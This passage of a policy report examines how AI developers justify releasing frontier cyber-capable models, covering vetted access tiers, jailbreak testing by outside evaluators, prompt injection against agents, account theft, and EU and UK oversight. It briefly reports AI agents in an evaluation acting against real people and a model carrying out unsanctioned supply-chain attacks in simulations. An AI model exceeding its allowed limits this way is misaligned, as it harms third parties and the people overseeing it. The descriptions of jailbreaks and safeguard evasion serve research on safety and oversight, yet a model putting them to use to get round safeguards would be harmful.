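| Daybreak Red | Models trained specially for cybersecurity | Advanced vulnerability research, testing exploits and authorised attacks on a customer's systems |

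According to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, users in both tiers must verify their identity, use stronger account security, accept continuous monitoring and sign a binding agreement. The Red models need separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI says it is taking further steps to restrict access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when the tiers opened, Blue users got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. The model itself could still refuse some requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. When Astra launched, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work with it to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Blue later.

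In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that an attack is possible) with the standard access tier and 92% with the Blue tier. For requests to carry out security testing by simulating an attacker, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

The standard figures are low, which is useful evidence that the default safeguards stop most direct requests. They also show how much help those safeguards deny to legitimate defenders outside the programme.

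Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. Axios reports a 95% response rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available through Red, on what appears to be the same evaluation. OpenAI says that it still monitors use under its trusted access programmes and blocks the highest-risk categories of help.

OpenAI also vets companies that work for others. Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build the models into their security products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* argues that such partners know their customers' systems and can help fix the flaws they find. A partner's customers don't automatically get direct access to the models. OpenAI probably has to rely on the partner to make sure that a customer owns the system it wants tested.

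### If someone steals a vetted account

Identity checks are weak evidence of who is using an account later. OpenAI's attacker model includes people using stolen trusted identities and vetted users who go beyond their approved work. Individual members who don't turn on OpenAI's Advanced Account Security get only standard access. Since 1 September, all Daybreak accounts have needed a hardware security key, a small device the user must have to log in.

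A key makes a stolen password much less useful. It doesn't help against a dishonest employee, and it may not help if an attacker takes control of a computer where the user is already logged in.

Someone who stole a Blue account could get most proof-of-concept exploits without a jailbreak. The remaining defences would be the blocks on the most dangerous work and OpenAI's monitoring. Monitoring is difficult because an authorised tester's normal work looks much like an attack. If OpenAI notices the theft, it can restrict or suspend the account, but it hasn't published how long this would take.

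If the programme had 20,000 accounts and attackers took over one in 2,000 each year, OpenAI would face ten takeovers a year. Each expansion of the programme adds accounts that someone could steal. Astra broke the operating system in less than 12 hours in the expert test, so if the blocks failed, a response that took a day might come too late.

OpenAI could measure this risk by having testers take over the accounts of willing customers without warning the monitoring staff. The testers would try to carry out a realistic attack on a test system and record how far they got before OpenAI cut them off. The result would be much stronger evidence for trust-based access than a list of login requirements.

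### GPT-6 Cyber and later models

OpenAI relied even more on vetting when it released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The company trains its Cyber models to do better at specialised security work and to refuse fewer requests that could serve both attackers and defenders.

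OpenAI says that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on many servers. Of those 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. An attacker would need ordinary access to a machine before using the Linux exploits, but could then take full control of it.

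The safety case for this model can't rely much on refusals, because OpenAI has deliberately reduced them. It depends mainly on who gets access and how well OpenAI monitors those users. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers and planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. Shao says OpenAI was also opening early testing of Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. Evidence from the first few customers may not hold for a larger and more varied group.

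Identity-based access has become common among leading developers. Anthropic's Glasswing programme gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, and Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

OpenAI applied a lower standard to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable members of the GPT-6 family. It rated both High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 91.5% for Astra. But a jailbreak of GPT-6 Sol would give an attacker less help, because the model succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws, while Astra succeeded in 31.5%.

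The GPT-6 Astra results don't automatically apply to the later GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI trains the classifiers that read a model's internal activity separately for each model, because those activity patterns differ between models. A safety case for GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore need new tests of those classifiers, new jailbreak tests, and evidence about who can use the model with fewer restrictions.

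### Outside tests and remaining risk

Four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak Astra before its release. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI judged the severity of a jailbreak by how much prohibited behaviour it unlocked and how much of its ability the model kept. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

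OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or say how long they worked. If they worked for 100 hours in total, finding nothing would be consistent with a rate of up to about one serious jailbreak every 33 hours. If they worked for 3,000 hours, the limit would be about one every 1,000 hours.

SecureBio tested the safeguards for biology, where Astra's rating is High. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, Astra's refusals alone scored 0.998 for safety. The two tests used different requests and scoring, but the gap between their results is a reason not to rely only on requests the developer chose.

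Gray Swan, another testing company, examined a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack another person's AI agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in the system card concern Astra's own conduct and how easily people can monitor it, so they aren't evidence about the misuse safeguards.

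OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like Astra, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. It has a team on call to respond to new ones, and is working with other companies on a common severity scale.

The framework requires the internal Safeguards Report to assess the risk that remains after all these measures. The public summary includes the judgement that the safeguards are sufficient, but gives no figure or level for the remaining risk. That judgement covers only severe harm as OpenAI defines it, so a series of attacks that caused $50 billion in damage and killed nobody would fall below the framework's threshold.

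## Outside testing, criticism and legal review

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own cases for releasing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and judged them good enough themselves. Outsiders can test the safeguards and criticise the arguments, and the European Commission can enforce some legal duties. But neither British nor EU law requires a company to get outside approval of its safeguards case before the model goes on sale.

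### How long a jailbreak takes

AISI can compare developers because it has tested many of their models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on research on more than 30 systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It says the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic's own tests were more reassuring, because two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions by a third or more.

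AISI's figure of a 40-fold difference in effort comes from testing two unnamed systems for biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the figure compares only two systems, in one of the best-defended areas. AISI reports much less progress on other kinds of misuse, and found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. According to Davies, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

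AISI found that more capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. It compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. A developer therefore can't assume that the same safeguards will work better on a more capable model.

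AISI had not published a second edition of the report by late October 2026, so the figures for 2026 come from separate tests. AISI found a jailbreak for single cyber questions on Claude Fable 5 within a few hours. According to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours.

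FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, measures how much a jailbreak costs rather than how long it takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's attempts to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed the test. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, which would put the cheapest jailbreak at about $140 or less.

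The novice in AISI's example safety case has almost $30,000, so a model that withstands $14,000 of attacks might still not stop that novice. GPT-5.6 Sol's strong result is also odd, because $14,000 should buy much more than a few hours of an expert's time. OpenAI had fixed the attacks AISI reported before the launch, which may explain the difference. AISI's testers may also have had more skill or better access.

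### What the testers could see

The access testers are given can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company let AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test prototypes of its classifiers before launch, on models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, its safeguards reports and the specific requests it prohibits. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they knew when a change had brought an attack closer to success.

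An ordinary attacker has none of this access. The government testers should find jailbreaks sooner than an equally skilled outsider would, so a safety case can use their times as a cautious estimate of how long an attacker would need. Their access can also lead to better repairs. After they developed one sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of patching that one method. AISI says its biosecurity testing with Anthropic and OpenAI revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

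But the companies give this access voluntarily. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would require legislation.

In September 2026 the US government interrupted the arrangement. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release early that month. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White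 House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House later dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days. By then it was too late to test the three models before their release.

AISI's own problems can also interrupt testing. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them acted against real people, an incident it reported in August. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most evaluation work by 1 October. A developer whose safety case relies on AISI's tests therefore needs to say what it will do if AISI can't run them.

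AISI also doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) says AISI's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. AISI's testers were still improving their attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

Outsiders with no special access can review what a company publishes. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable it is. Such a review can show that a company has left out the number of red-team hours, but it can't easily show that a published number is wrong.

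### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without enough of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and assess whether it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

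AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the AI versions leave out the methods those industries use.

They also have more specific objections, for example that the claim about novel attacks in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. They add that none of the AI safety-case work they list had been formally peer reviewed.

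Their remedy is to base the safety case on a risk assessment that covers the system's whole life:

1. Identify the hazards and the events through which they could cause harm.
2. Eliminate hazards where possible.
3. Make the remaining hazards less likely to cause harm, or make the harm less severe.
4. Record the risk that remains, and have the person or organisation responsible decide whether to accept it.
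5. Write an argument, with evidence, that covers development, deployment and the period after deployment.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate part of this with AI help for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model learns about these subjects from its training data, and the developer can't remove all the relevant material, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse harmful requests. This training is also imperfect, so the developer then trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The developer may decide to accept a side effect, such as a model that flatters its users more.

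### Does the remedy fit misuse?

Feakins and colleagues call this body of work "alignment safety cases". They include AISI's 2025 example, even though its adversary is a person, not the model. Their criticism of the example is partly right. It covers the period after release in some detail, with continuous red teaming and a month to correct problems, but includes little about how the developer trained the model.

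That is a real gap for biological misuse, because a jailbreak can't extract dangerous material that the model never learned. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Filtering is less promising for cyber misuse, because a model needs much the same knowledge to fix a flaw as to exploit it.

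Looking at the whole life of a system can also reveal routes that a red team would never test. Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors for eleven months because of a setting meant for internal use. A hazard review that listed everyone with access to the model, including people who help train it, would have been more likely to find this than more attacks on the public product.

The aircraft comparison works less well. Engineers understand the forces on a wing well enough to predict how it will behave, and no attacker chooses those forces to exploit its weakest point. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of which jailbreaks will work. A record of careful design is useful evidence, especially as AISI finds that how well safeguards work depends on the developer's effort, but a misuse safety case still needs people to attack the finished system.

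The weapons example also has no attacker model. It shows how to add one kind of training after another, but not how long a novice would need to get past them all, or whether one jailbreak could defeat both kinds. Feakins and colleagues would need to add an attacker model, as Bloomfield and colleagues did for industrial devices.

People who write AI safety cases have already answered some of these points. In 2024, AISI defined a safety case as covering "a particular training or deployment context". Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted for deciding whether to continue training. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI discussed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues consider these treatments too brief, and object that separate cases for each stage could hide how the stages affect each other.

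The argument for separate stages is that developers need to make decisions before all the evidence exists. A company has to decide whether to train a model before anyone can try to jailbreak it. It could write a safety case for each decision and keep a shared log of hazards, so that the release team can see which ones the training team left unresolved. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, so the two sides may differ little in practice.

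### Confirmation bias

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to look for evidence that it is safe. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes or wants to believe. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases encourage this bias because their purpose is to show that a system is safe.

The effect can be large even if everyone is honest. Suppose testers find a serious jailbreak once every 100 hours on average. A 100-hour test then has about a 37% chance of finding nothing. If the developer patches each jailbreak and repeats the test, but testers keep finding new ones at the same average rate, the chance of at least one clean result in three tests is about 75%. The developer may then sincerely believe that the last patch solved the problem and use the clean test as evidence.

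Established industries have had the same trouble. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined this work, and that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He also found that QinetiQ, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, had not done its job properly. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could also end up with "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided.

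The remedy is to look for evidence against the safety case. Before testing, a developer can write down which results would make it delay the release, and afterwards it can report every test, not just the last one. In November 2026 AISI published a case study showing how the choice of attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. The people who choose the attacks should therefore have a reason to want the safeguards to fail.

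In AISI's example case, red team members earn a bonus for increasing the estimated risk. But nobody has a similar incentive to challenge the four claims that rest on expert judgement alone. One of these is that the assistant can cause unacceptable harm through only one pathway. The developer could pay a second group of experts to look for another pathway and give them the same capability tests.

Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections don't rule out using both. A greater difficulty is that the developer holds most of the evidence, so an outsider could write a convincing risk case only with the kind of access that Anthropic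 gave the government testers.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), a post from Redwood Research, proposes that developers concentrate on gathering evidence about risk. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which at least don't have to conclude that a model is safe. But Anthropic still rates its own risk, so it still has an incentive to reach that conclusion. It changed its February rating only after finding out about the contractor chats.

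### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show that it complies in another adequate way.

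Under the code, a company sets its own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. The criteria normally include measurable levels of capability. The company also has to allow a safety margin, in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards work less well than expected. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It then has to give the Commission's AI Office a report that includes:

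- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders contributed.

This is close to a safeguards case, although the code doesn't require a claim tree. The list of conditions may be its most useful part. The developer in AISI's example might write that its justification lapses if the red team finds a universal jailbreak in less than 20 hours, or if a tool that finds them goes on sale for less than $30,000. An outsider could check either condition. A condition such as "a significant change in the threat" would be much less useful, because the developer could always argue that the change was not yet significant.

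The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as one of the listed conditions, a serious incident, or a major change in what the model can do or how people use it. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. But a company can only report problems it has noticed. Anthropic, for example, could not have reported that its classifiers were off for contractors while it still believed they were on.

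The code also requires independent outside experts to evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The company chooses the evaluators.

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so millions of people may be using the model before any official has read the argument.

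Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require better safeguards. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the company to withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can demand access that AISI has to ask for. It can also cite written duties, whereas the US order that took Fable 5 offline in June relied on export controls. But the law doesn't specify how much misuse risk is acceptable. Each company first sets its own criteria, and the Commission can then object that they are inappropriate or that the company hasn't followed them.

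### Acceptance before operation

According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965. Offshore oil and gas installations came under safety-case regulations in 1992. In both industries, the regulator can stop an operator from starting operations. An offshore operator may not run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. A nuclear operator needs a site licence, and may also need the regulator's consent for important steps such as restarting a reactor after a planned shutdown.

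| | British nuclear and offshore industries | EU code for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard for acceptable risk? | The law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable | The company sets criteria, which the Commission can challenge |
| When does the regulator see the case? | Before operation | Usually by the time of release |
| Can the company start without the regulator's agreement? | No | Yes |
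| What happens after a major change? | The operator may need fresh permission | The company updates its report |

Because a reactor needs prior acceptance, its operator has to wait if the evidence about it is unclear. A company can release an AI model without prior acceptance, so if the evidence about the model's safeguards is unclear, the public bears the risk while the Commission investigates.

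The main argument against prior acceptance for AI is that new models come out so quickly. A reactor can run for decades, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models less than three weeks later. If a regulator took six months to review a model, open-weight models might have nearly caught up with it by the time the review finished. Defenders would also have to wait for a model that could help them fix flaws.

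A regulator could reduce the delay by following the nuclear practice of concentrating on important steps. It might accept a developer's safeguards for models up to a stated level of capability, and require new consent only when a model exceeds that level or the safeguards become weaker. Under such a rule, GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, would have needed consent, but GPT-6 Luna might not have.

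A regulator would also need people who can judge the evidence, and AISI has many of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for private testing companies. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify companies that meet them, which would increase the supply of qualified reviewers. But if developers choose and pay their own reviewers, a reviewer that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Britain's nuclear regulator avoids this by using its own inspectors and charging the operators for their time.
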